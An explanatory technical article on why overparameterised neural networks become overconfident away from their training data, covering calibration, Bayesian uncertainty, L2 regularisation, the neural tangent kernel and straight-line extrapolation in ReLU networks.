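# Why overparameterised neural networks are overconfident far from their training data, and what L2 regularisation changes

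## What it means for a network to be overconfident away from its data

A model is overconfident when its confidence in its predictions exceeds their accuracy. Neural networks often make highly confident predictions on inputs unlike any of their training examples, even when their confidence matches their accuracy quite well on inputs that resemble those examples. L2 regularisation, a common penalty on large weights, changes this behaviour, but whether it raises or lowers confidence depends on how confidence is defined.

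### Networks, training and spare parameters

The simplest standard neural network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With one input x and one hidden layer of m units, the whole network is

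$$f_\theta(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\; w_j x + c_j).$$

The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers together: the weights w and v and the biases c and b.

Training means choosing parameters θ to reduce a loss function J(θ), which measures how badly the network fits the training data. For regression, where the target is a number, J is usually the sum of squared errors. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and takes many small steps downhill, θ ← θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where ε is the learning rate. Only the training points enter J, so training does not directly constrain the function's value anywhere else.

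A network is overparameterised when it has enough parameters that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Even small networks have many parameters. The handwritten-digit classifier in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) has only four units in each of its two hidden layers, yet it has 3,210 parameters. A network with one input and 50 hidden units has 151, which is plenty for a dataset of 20 points. Practitioners choose overparameterised networks because, as Hanada explains, they rarely know the right formula in advance, so they start with more parameters than the problem needs and add something to restrain the network.

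### The gap and the region beyond the data

Suppose that the training inputs form two clusters, one between −3 and −1 and the other between 1 and 3:

```
   beyond   |  cluster  |     gap     |  cluster  |   beyond
------------|•••• ••• ••|-------------|•• •••• •••|------------> x
           -3          -1             1           3
```

The two clusters make up the training region. Between them, from −1 to 1, is a gap with no data. Extrapolation is prediction for any input outside the training region, whether in the gap or beyond the outermost data points. More generally, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike those the training distribution produces. The same distinction applies to photographs and text, even though they can't be plotted on a single axis.

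The data constrain the curve on both sides of the gap but on only one side of the region past x = 3, where the distance from the data can grow without limit. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a well-calibrated network should be uncertain in both regions. A method can be suitably uncertain in one and overconfident in the other, so tests have to cover both.

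### Five things that "confidence" can mean

An ordinary regression network outputs one value with no error bar, but its loss function implies one. If every observation equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation σ, then the parameters that minimise the squared error are also those that make the data most likely. The implied error bar is σ everywhere, whether in the clusters, in the gap or at x = 100. Anyone who uses the typical error on held-out data as the error bar for all inputs makes the same assumption. The network is overconfident if its errors away from the data are much larger than σ. Hanada gives a simple example with a degree-five polynomial fitted to six points scattered around y = x². The curve passes through all six points, so the training error is zero, but it swings wildly outside the data. The output also gives no warning that an input is unfamiliar. *Exactness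 at Inference* (2026) attributes this to the network performing the same operation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.

**Softmax confidence.** A classifier with K classes computes K raw outputs, the logits a₁, …, a_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{a_i}}.$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes. These probabilities always add up to one over a fixed list of classes, so a digit classifier has no way to output "not a digit". Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* uses the example of a shoe that such a classifier labels "2" with 100% confidence. For inputs that do belong to one of the classes, overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds accuracy. No label is right for the shoe, so any high confidence is too high. It is less clear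 how low the confidence should be. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* uses the example of the letter B, which could pass for an 8 or a squashed 13 but hardly for a 2, so giving every digit 10% would also be a mistake.

**A predicted variance.** A regression network can have two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training then minimises, over the data points, the sum of

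$$\log \sigma(x) \;+\; \frac12\left(\frac{y-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)^{2},$$

which is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, up to a constant. The second term punishes a variance that is too small for the error, and the first punishes one that is needlessly large. The test here is coverage. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the mean should contain about 95% of outcomes, and Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call error bars over-confident when the observed share falls below the advertised one. The weakness is plain enough: σ²(x) is itself a network output, and away from the data it is as much an extrapolation as μ(x).

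Error bars can abruptly stop covering the observations at the edge of the data. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) reports a test that compared methods on 40 noisy points of y = x³ between −4 and 4 and required predictions from −8 to 8. One method had good error bars among the data points, but its band did not enclose the observations outside them. The noise has a standard deviation of 3, while the true curve climbs from 64 at x = 4 to 512 at x = 8, so an error bar that is right for the noise doesn't show how far the predicted curve might be from the true one.

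An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, typically from different random starting parameters. Its spread at an input x is the standard deviation of the networks' predictions there. The spread works as a confidence measure because the networks agree where the data constrain them and, ideally, disagree elsewhere. Google PAIR reports that they typically disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. An ensemble is overconfident where its members agree closely on an answer that is wrong by much more than their spread.

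**The variance of a Bayesian posterior.** The Bayesian approach keeps every setting of the parameters in play. It begins with a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over parameters before any data, and updates it on the dataset D to give the posterior p(θ | D). The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

If weight settings that fit the data equally well give different values at x, the predictive distribution there is broad. The posterior cannot be computed exactly for most networks, so practitioners approximate it. Predictions can be overconfident because the approximation is narrower than the true posterior, or because a wrong prior makes the true posterior itself too narrow.

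Foong and colleagues traced the first fault to the approximation rather than the network. They used several approximations to fit a network of 50 hidden units to a noisy sine wave observed in two separated clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, gave narrow error bars at the clusters and wider ones in the gap. Mean-field variational inference, which needs less computation and treats the weights as independent, gave error bars of similar size in both places.

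A simplified case shows why. Fix the first layer of a ReLU network and let only the output weights vary, independently. The variance of the output is then

$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \operatorname{Var} b + \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(v_j)\,\max(0,\; w_j x + c_j)^2.$$

Every term is a convex function of x, so the sum is too. A convex function cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends, so the error bar in the gap cannot exceed the larger of the error bars at its two edges. The same formula can grow without limit past the outermost points. Such a method may therefore have suitably wide error bars far out and still be overconfident in the gap. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) extends the comparison to five-dimensional inputs, where mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time, were often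 more confident between two clusters than at them.

### Noise and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome itself is random, or because the data have not settled what the function is. The usual names are aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a clean test case: someone who knew the exact probability of each class at x would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if two classes were equally likely. For a numerical target the two parts add up, as Haußmann and colleagues set out:

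$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

In the sine-wave experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so the first term was 0.01 at every x. Only the second term can reflect the gap in the training data.

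Different measures of confidence capture different parts of the total uncertainty. Ensemble spread estimates only the epistemic part. The *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If each network in an ensemble must name the likelier side, they will all name heads, so the spread is zero even though the next toss is almost pure chance. A single softmax output mixes epistemic uncertainty with randomness in the outcome itself. A prediction of 50% for each of two classes may mean that the network has seen many similar inputs and the outcome is evenly split, or that the input lies between two familiar kinds.

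How much more data reduces uncertainty in the gap between the two clusters depends on where the new points fall. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, notes that epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty about the trained parameters, which a larger training set would reduce. But a million more points inside the clusters would do little to reduce uncertainty in the gap. Haußmann and colleagues similarly observe that shifts between training and use do not disappear as the original dataset grows.

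The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. A die roll is noise in a simple model but predictable in one that tracks the die's motion, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split contains contradictions. For behaviour away from the data, it is enough to call uncertainty at x epistemic if new measurements at x would reduce it.

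### Calibration near the data and confidence far away

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the predictions are right. Of all the predictions that a classifier makes with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts N held-out predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

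A bin of 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence adds nothing to the calibration error if 900 are correct. If only 700 are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.2.

Every quantity in this formula comes from the held-out inputs, which normally have the same source as the training inputs. A digit classifier can score zero and still label the shoe a "2", because the test set contains no shoes. Haußmann and colleagues state that most methods of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution.

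Foong and colleagues showed that testing on randomly held-out points can miss failures that appear in gaps in the training data. On standard regression datasets, they first held out points at random, as is customary, and mean-field inference was among the best methods. They then sorted each dataset along one input dimension at a time and held out the middle third, which left a gap in the training data. With this split, mean-field inference failed badly on two of the datasets, energy and naval.

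Overconfidence far from the data can be judged by two standards. The first is empirical, and a network fails it if its errors on outcomes collected there exceed its stated uncertainty. By the second, a network is overconfident if its stated uncertainty is narrower than the range of functions that the data allow, even if it happens to guess the right continuation with a tiny error bar. That range can be very wide. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that infinitely many processes agree on a finite training window and "disagree arbitrarily outside it". Experiments mostly use the first standard because it needs only measurements, whereas the second needs a view about which functions are plausible, which a prior can supply.

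### The L2 penalty and the prior it implies

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = J(\theta) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert^2 = \sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The penalty strength λ sets how much training favours small weights over fitting the data. At λ = 0 only the fit matters, and a very large λ drives all the parameters towards zero whatever the data, though many implementations leave the biases out of the penalty. Hanada gives the usual motive, which is that overfitted models often have large parameters that nearly cancel at the training points, and the penalty discourages this.

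The gradient of the penalty is 2λθ, so a step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - 2\varepsilon\lambda)\,\theta - \varepsilon\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}.$$

Each step first shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction (0.1% if ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.05), which is called weight decay. Hanada uses "weight decay" and "L2 regularisation" interchangeably, which is correct for plain gradient descent but not for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, they rescale its gradient too, whereas weight decay applied directly shrinks all weights by the same fraction.

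The penalty also has a Bayesian meaning. Let J be the negative log-likelihood, −log p(D | θ), and let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance s² for each parameter. Then

$$p(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid \theta)\; e^{-\lVert\theta\rVert^2/2s^2}$$

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D) \;=\; J(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{2s^2}.$$

The parameters that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable under the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. The conversion assumes that J is a sum over the training points. If J is instead an average over N points, as in much software, the same prior corresponds to λ/N, so values of λ from different experiments are not directly comparable.

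The equivalence concerns only the peak of the posterior. Minimising the penalised loss yields one network and discards the width of the distribution around it, which represented the epistemic uncertainty. λ also affects that width, with different consequences for ensembles and posteriors than for a single network. The gap tests of Foong and colleagues included a single MAP network of this kind, with a constant error bar. It performed about as well as the Bayesian methods on three datasets, but on the energy and naval datasets its average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than that of the best method. Each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the probability density given to the true outcome.

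## Why the training data leave predictions elsewhere undetermined

Gradient descent changes a model's weights only in directions that affect its outputs at the training points. An overparameterised model has many other directions in which its weights could change, and these can affect its predictions away from the data.

### Two weights and one training point

Take the model f = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are features, meaning numbers computed from the input. The only training point has features (1, 0) and target 2, so the squared error is

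$$J(w) = (w_1 - 2)^2.$$

The weight w₂ does not appear in J, so its gradient is always zero and gradient descent never moves it. A run that starts at w = (−0.3, 0.7) ends at (2, 0.7). The trained model correctly predicts 2 at the training point, but at features (0, 1) it predicts 0.7, the random initial value of w₂. A run that starts with w₂ = −1.4 would fit the data equally well and predict −1.4 there, so separately trained models can disagree however long they are trained.

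With an L2 penalty, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$(w_1-2)^2 + \lambda\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2), \qquad\text{with solution}\qquad w_1 = \frac{2}{1+\lambda},\quad w_2 = 0.$$

At λ = 0.1 the prediction at the training point falls slightly, to 1.82, and the prediction at (0, 1) is now 0 whatever the starting weights were. This 0 comes from the penalty, because the training data contain no information about the unseen direction. They give no reason to prefer 0 to 0.7, and if the true value at (0, 1) were 5, the training data would be the same and the model would still predict 0.

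Training may stop long before w₂ reaches zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, a thousand steps of weight decay reduce w₂ only from 0.7 to 0.686.

The penalised prediction also depends on how the model is written. Writing it as f = u₁(φ₁ + φ₂) + u₂φ₂ gives exactly the same set of functions, with w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁ + u₂. For the same data, a penalty on u₁² + u₂² gives u₁ = 2/(1+λ) and u₂ = 0. The prediction at (0, 1) therefore rises from 0 to 2/(1+λ), which equals the prediction at the training point and is nearly 2 when λ is small.

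### The null space and the minimum-norm solution

Suppose the model has P weights and is trained on N points. Let F be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training points, so that Fw is the list of training predictions. The null space of F is the set of weight changes v with Fv = 0, which are the changes that leave every training prediction the same. If P exceeds N, the null space has at least P − N dimensions.

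The gradient of the squared error is 2Fᵀ(Fw − y), where y is the list of targets. This is a combination of the rows of F, and every row is perpendicular to the null space. Gradient descent therefore leaves the null-space part of the starting weights w₀ untouched. If the rows of F are linearly independent and the learning rate is small enough, the weights converge to

$$w_\infty = \underbrace{F^\top (FF^\top)^{-1} y}_{\text{minimum-norm fit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(I - F^\top (FF^\top)^{-1}F\big)\,w_0}_{\text{left over from the start}}.$$

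The first term is the minimum-norm interpolant, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The second affects the prediction at a new input only if that input's features are not a linear combination of the training inputs' features.

Fitting a straight line to one point shows how this freedom grows with distance. If the only observation is 2 at x = 1, every line f(x) = ax + c with a + c = 2 fits it. Raising a by t and lowering c by t changes the prediction by t(x − 1), which is zero at the data point and 9t at x = 10. The minimum-norm fit is a = c = 1, which predicts 11 at x = 10, so small weights do not guarantee a flat function or a small prediction. If the software's default leaves the bias c out of the penalty, the solution is instead the flat line f(x) = 2, which predicts 2 at x = 10.

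Linear regression with an L2 penalty is known as ridge regression, and its solution has a form that mentions only similarities between inputs:

$$f(x) = k(x)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y.$$

Here K = FFᵀ contains the dot products between the features of each pair of training points, and k(x) contains the dot products between the features of the new input x and those of each training point. This dot product is the kernel, or similarity function, and the formula is called kernel ridge regression. As λ approaches zero, the formula gives the minimum-norm fit. If x has zero similarity to every training point, then f(x) = 0 whatever the training targets were.

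The penalty shrinks the fit most in directions that the data constrain only weakly. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s, it multiplies the fitted component by s/(s + λ). With λ = 0.1, a direction with s = 10 keeps 99% of its fitted value, while one with s = 0.01 keeps 9%.

### From linear models to wide networks

An MLP is not linear in its weights, but for small changes from the starting weights θ₀ it is nearly so:

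$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the initial network's output with respect to its weights. The dot product of these gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In the limit of infinite width, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, explain, the weights move so little that the kernel stays fixed throughout training, provided that the initialisation and learning rate have the right scale. Training to zero squared error then gives

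$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where f₀(x) is the output of the untrained network at x and f₀(X) lists its outputs at the training inputs. The initial output f₀(x) plays the same part as the leftover 0.7 in the two-weight model. Where the similarities k(x) are zero, it survives training unchanged.

A related formula, which Pedro Domingos introduced in 2020, does not need the network to be wide. For gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, the chain rule gives

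$$f_T(x) - f_0(x) = -\int_0^T \Big[\tfrac1N \sum_n g_n(t)\, K_t(x_n, x)\Big]\, dt.$$

The kernel K_t is the same gradient dot product, evaluated with the weights at time t, and gₙ(t) is the slope of the loss at training point n with respect to the network's output there. Each training error changes the prediction at x in proportion to K_t, which measures the similarity between x and that training input at time t. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training on random batches and to common optimisers, including Adam. In Adam's version of the kernel, parameters whose recent gradients were large count for less, so the choice of optimiser can also affect predictions away from the data. The formula describes a finished run but doesn't forecast one, because K_t depends on the path the weights took.

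That dependence is also where the NTK approximation fails. In networks of practical width, the gradient features change during training. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside it, then found the 100 training points most similar to each of several chosen inputs. These neighbours came from both classes when similarity was measured by ordinary distance, but increasingly from one class as training went on when it was measured by gradients. Fixed kernels cannot capture this kind of learning, and the best ordinary networks outperform them by a wide margin.

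However, the similarity a network learns may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. In another of their experiments, a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Its gradient features formed separate clusters for those five digits but no distinct clusters for the unseen digits 5 to 9.

An L2 penalty can take a network out of the NTK regime. For a network with 151 weights and 20 training points, at least 131 directions in weight space initially have no first-order effect on the training predictions. The loss does not constrain the weights along those directions, so prolonged weight decay shrinks their components there towards zero, far from the starting point where the linear approximation was valid. The kernel ridge formula carries over more directly if the penalty is on the distance from the starting weights, λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The prediction at an input with no similarity to the data is then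 the initial output f₀(x) rather than zero.

### A hidden unit that the data never switch on

In a ReLU network, the training data can leave a single hidden unit undetermined. Guo and colleagues fitted the line y = 2x + 1 with six units of the form aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ), using 100 training inputs from 0 to 1.98. When all six thresholds bᵢ started at 1, every unit received gradients. When one threshold instead started at 2, just past the last training input, that unit output zero on all the training data, so its gradient was zero and its threshold never moved. Beyond x = 2, the unit added an untrained term, a₆(x − 2), to the prediction. The test loss stayed higher than in the first setup.

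An L2 penalty would shrink a₆ towards zero and remove the extra bend. That would help here because the true function is a straight line. But if the true function bent at x = 2, the training data would be identical and the penalty would still remove the bend.

### Which functions very wide networks choose

A toy model of an infinitely wide MLP shows which features the minimum-norm solution favours when many kinds fit the data. In this model, only the output weights change during training, so the last hidden layer provides a fixed, infinite set of random features. This is simpler than the full NTK, which also includes gradients with respect to earlier layers.

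Suppose each of N training inputs has a label of +1 or −1. A fraction q of the features are perfect, meaning they match the label on every training input. The rest are random, set to +1 or −1 by a coin flip for each input. Either kind could fit the labels, so the question is how much each contributes to the fit.

In the minimum-norm fit, the weight on a feature is proportional to its dot product with the list of labels. That is N for a perfect feature and typically about √N, with either sign, for a random one. A feature's contribution to the fit is its weight times the same dot product again, so it is proportional to N² for a perfect feature and to N, on average, for a random one. Allowing for how many there are of each,

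$$\frac{\text{contribution of perfect features}}{\text{contribution of random features}} = \frac{qN}{1-q}.$$

Random features dominate unless q is larger than about 1/N. With 1,000 training points and one perfect feature in a million, the perfect features supply only 0.1% of the fit. At a new input, the coin flips average out to zero. Even if the perfect features are still right there, the output has size

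$$|f(x)| = \frac{qN}{qN + 1 - q} \approx 0.001,$$

although the network outputs exactly +1 or −1 at every training point. An L2 penalty would not make the network prefer the perfect features, because it scales down both contributions by the same factor.

If perfect features become rarer with their complexity C, measured in bits, as q = 2⁻ᶜ, they dominate only once the number of training points N exceeds about 2ᶜ. A trillion training points would be enough for features of about 40 bits. But both the exponential rule and the coin flips are assumptions. Real hidden units respond similarly to similar inputs, so a wide network's output does not drop to almost zero at every new input.

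In experiments with shallow MLPs on four-point datasets with two-dimensional inputs, small networks learned many different functions from run to run, most of them fairly simple and jagged. Wider networks learned smoother functions that varied less between runs and seemed to approach a single limit. These observations come from comparing plots by eye. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) explains only part of this consistency, because infinite width fixes the kernel but leaves the initial output f₀(x) random, so runs agree closely only if that output is small. Four points do not determine a function on a plane, so agreement between wide networks is not evidence that the function they agree on is correct.

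### Why smoothness near the data is not enough

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* argues that predictions away from the training data remain undetermined even if the true function is assumed to be smooth or simple. It compares sin x with its degree-nine Taylor polynomial, a sum of five powers of x that approximates the sine near zero. Both functions are smooth and have short formulas. Between −π and π, their root-mean-square difference is 0.0016, about 0.2% of the size of the sine. Between π and 3π, the polynomial reaches about 800, while the sine stays within ±1.

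The paper turns this into a theorem about how well data from the training region can distinguish two candidates. Suppose that the true function is one of two known functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training inputs is at most δ. There are n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing between the two, the probability of a correct choice, in the worse of the two cases, is at most

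$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The success rate in the worse of the two cases is at most the average over both, so the proof bounds the average. For fixed inputs, the test must choose between two Gaussian distributions with the same noise and different means. The best test compares their likelihoods, and its success rate is Φ(S/2σ), where S² is the sum of the squared differences between the two functions at the inputs. This success rate is a concave function of S², and the average of S² is at most nδ², so averaging over random inputs gives the bound.

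For the sine and its polynomial, with 100 observations and noise of 0.1, the bound is 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Reaching 95% would require at least about 42,000 observations. The bound applies to every method that uses only data from the training region, including cross-validation, which scores models on held-out parts of the training data.

With enough data or little enough noise, the theorem's bound approaches 100% and rules nothing out. The paper's main experiments with the sine fall in that range, so they show what particular models do rather than what is impossible.

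Even perfect data from the training region cannot distinguish some pairs of functions. Adding r·max(0, x − b) to a function, where b is the right-hand edge of the training region, leaves the function unchanged inside the region but changes its slope by r beyond b. A ReLU network can represent this added term with a single hidden unit that outputs zero on all the training data.

A strong enough assumption can exclude such pairs. For example, if a function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, its exact values on any interval determine it everywhere. But the sine and its polynomial are both analytic, and a little noise makes them hard to tell apart.

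Weaker assumptions help near the data, but they constrain the function less as the distance from the data grows. Suppose the true slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction, and the function is 0 at the edges of the clusters in the earlier diagram. Its value must lie between −2 and 2 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. It can be anywhere from −14 to 14 at x = 10, seven units past the last cluster.

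A trained network can also extrapolate in a way that matches neither candidate. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* reports an MLP with five hidden layers of 256 units, fitted to noise-free values of sin x between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% in that range. Between π and 3π, its error was 155.9% against sin x and 100.6% against the polynomial. When the same architecture received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs repeat every 2π, so each point outside the original range gives the network the same inputs as a point inside it.

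The right features help only if the model also extrapolates correctly in them. In the paper's test on real planets, models fitted to the orbital periods of 1,881 planets close to their stars predicted the periods of 481 planets farther out. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of the period is linear in the logarithms of the orbit's size and the star's mass. Linear regression on these inputs had an error of 3.8% on the planets farther out. An MLP with the same inputs had an error of 4.4% on the closer planets but 60.9% on those farther out.

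Data from just outside the training region can settle the choice between particular candidates. The paper compared four sets of features for fitting a sine: sine and cosine, polynomials of degree seven and nine, and x alone. Cross-validation picked sine and cosine in 244 of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. Validation on a strip just past the edge of the training region picked sine and cosine every time. But a function that diverges from the sine only beyond the strip would pass the same check.

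A model that fits better inside the training region can be worse outside it. In a test on periodic functions of several variables, features with a frequency 10% too low had an average error of 0.004 inside the region, while features with the exact frequency had 0.008. Outside the region, the features with the wrong frequency had an error of 0.258, about thirty times that of the exact features. Choosing λ by held-out error carries the same risk, because the held-out points come from the same region as the training data.

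## How ReLU networks extend in straight lines and reach near-certainty

Far enough from the training data, a ReLU network's output along any ray is a straight line, even though the data are also consistent with other continuations. In a classifier, the logits follow straight lines with different slopes, so the differences between them keep growing and the softmax confidence approaches 100%.

### Straight pieces joined at kinks

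A hidden unit max(0, wx + c) is zero on one side of the point x = −c/w and a sloping line on the other. A weighted sum of such units is therefore straight except at these points, its kinks. With one input and 50 hidden units in a single layer, the function has at most 50 kinks and 51 straight pieces. To the right of the last kink, the only active units with a slope are those with positive input weights, so the network continues for ever with slope

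$$\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} v_j w_j.$$

With several inputs, the pieces are flat regions instead of line segments. For a given input x, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each hidden unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with one hidden layer then computes

$$f(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_2 D W_1.$$

V and a stay the same for all inputs with the same on/off pattern. These inputs form a region on which the function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, so the whole network is piecewise affine. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Each region is also convex, meaning it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the general form for deeper networks,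 which also covers convolutions, skip connections, and average and max pooling.

Training data help to place the kinks. *Exactness at Inference* reports a test with networks of 12 hidden units, fitted to y = x² between −3 and 3. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Most of the improvement came from better placement. Beyond x = 3, there are no data to determine where the curve should bend.

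### Why a ray ends up in one region

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves αx away from the origin in a straight line. Hein and colleagues state in Lemma 3.1 that αx stays in a single region once α is large enough.

The proof needs only that the regions are convex and finite in number. If the ray left a region and later came back, convexity would place the segment between the two visits inside the region, so the ray could not have left. The ray can therefore visit each region only once, and because there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one. From then on, f(αx) = αVx + a with fixed V and a, which is a straight line in α.

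The lemma doesn't limit how far out the last kink can lie. A unit with w = 0.001 and c = −1 has its kink at x = 1,000, and a very wide network can have very many regions. The lemma therefore allows a network to follow a curved target closely far past the data before straightening out.

### How soon the straight line begins

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks. They assume the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime of infinitely wide networks. Let v be a direction and t the distance travelled along it. There is a slope β_v, which depends on the direction and the training data, such that for any h > 0

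$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \varepsilon \qquad\text{once } t \text{ is of order } \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

The difference between the local slope and its final value therefore shrinks as O(1/t), so at ten times the distance, about a tenth of the difference remains.

The rate comes from the random positions of the kinks. Along the ray, a hidden unit receives the input tg + c, where g and c are independent standard normal numbers, so its kink is at t = −c/g. The share of units whose kink is still ahead at distance t is

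$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{t},$$

which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. Only these units can still change the slope. There are infinitely many of them at any distance, so counting regions would not have given the result.

Networks of ordinary width behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained ReLU MLPs with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units on simple nonlinear functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each trained network, they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training region outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. The R² of the fit, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases according to the paper's appendix, but in every case according to the main text.

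That threshold is less strict than it sounds. The predictions extended past the edge of the training region by about ten times its radius, and a straight line fitted to a perfect parabola over that stretch would have an R² of about 0.955. A bend close to the data would hardly lower R². Still, the result shows that these networks don't usually follow a curved target far beyond the data.

ReLU MLPs consequently failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots in these experiments. They could extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs if the training settings were suitable. That function has a kink wherever an input changes sign, but it is a straight line along every ray from the origin.

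For regression, the consequence is easy to calculate. A network that has learned x² up to x = 3 and continues along the tangent there predicts 6x − 9, so its error is

$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2.$$

The error is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. If the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the network's error bar was also 0.1 everywhere, the prediction at x = 6 would be off by 90 error bars.

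### When the straight line is the right answer

A network that extends in straight lines can extrapolate a linear target correctly, but only if it learns the right slope on every side of the data. Xu and colleagues proved that, in the NTK regime, a two-layer ReLU network learns a linear target exactly from 2d examples, where d is the input dimension, if the examples consist of d mutually perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. A more practical version of the theorem only requires the training distribution to include a connected set that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. The network then converges to the linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows.

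The directions that the training data cover matter because a ReLU network can have different slopes on opposite sides of the origin. In a network with one input and no biases, only units with negative input weights are on for negative x. If all the training inputs are positive, these units are never on during training, so the slope for negative x stays untrained. In the experiments, errors on linear targets were much larger when some inputs were always positive, always negative or fixed at 0.1 during training.

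Ordinary data can also leave out directions. In an example from Xu and colleagues, camels appear only in deserts in an image collection, so some combinations of animal and background are missing.

*Exactness at Inference* makes a similar distinction between what a network can represent and what the data show. A ReLU network can represent |x| exactly, and the paper reports essentially no error outside the training interval when that interval contains the kink at zero. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven.

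These theorems assume exact targets and infinite width, and the more practical one also assumes unlimited data. Real data can fall well short of these assumptions. The MLP fitted to planetary orbits extrapolated poorly even though its inputs made Kepler's law linear.

### What other activation functions do

How a network extends beyond its training data depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function applied in each hidden unit. *Exactness at Inference* compares three activation functions on y = x², using 64 hidden units and training inputs between −3 and 3. All three networks fitted the training region almost exactly. Outside it, the ReLU network continued along a line close to 6x − 9. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends, and the sigmoid network's output levelled off too, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are well above 9, the value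 of x² at the edge of the training data, because the hidden units reach their limits one by one as the input moves outwards.

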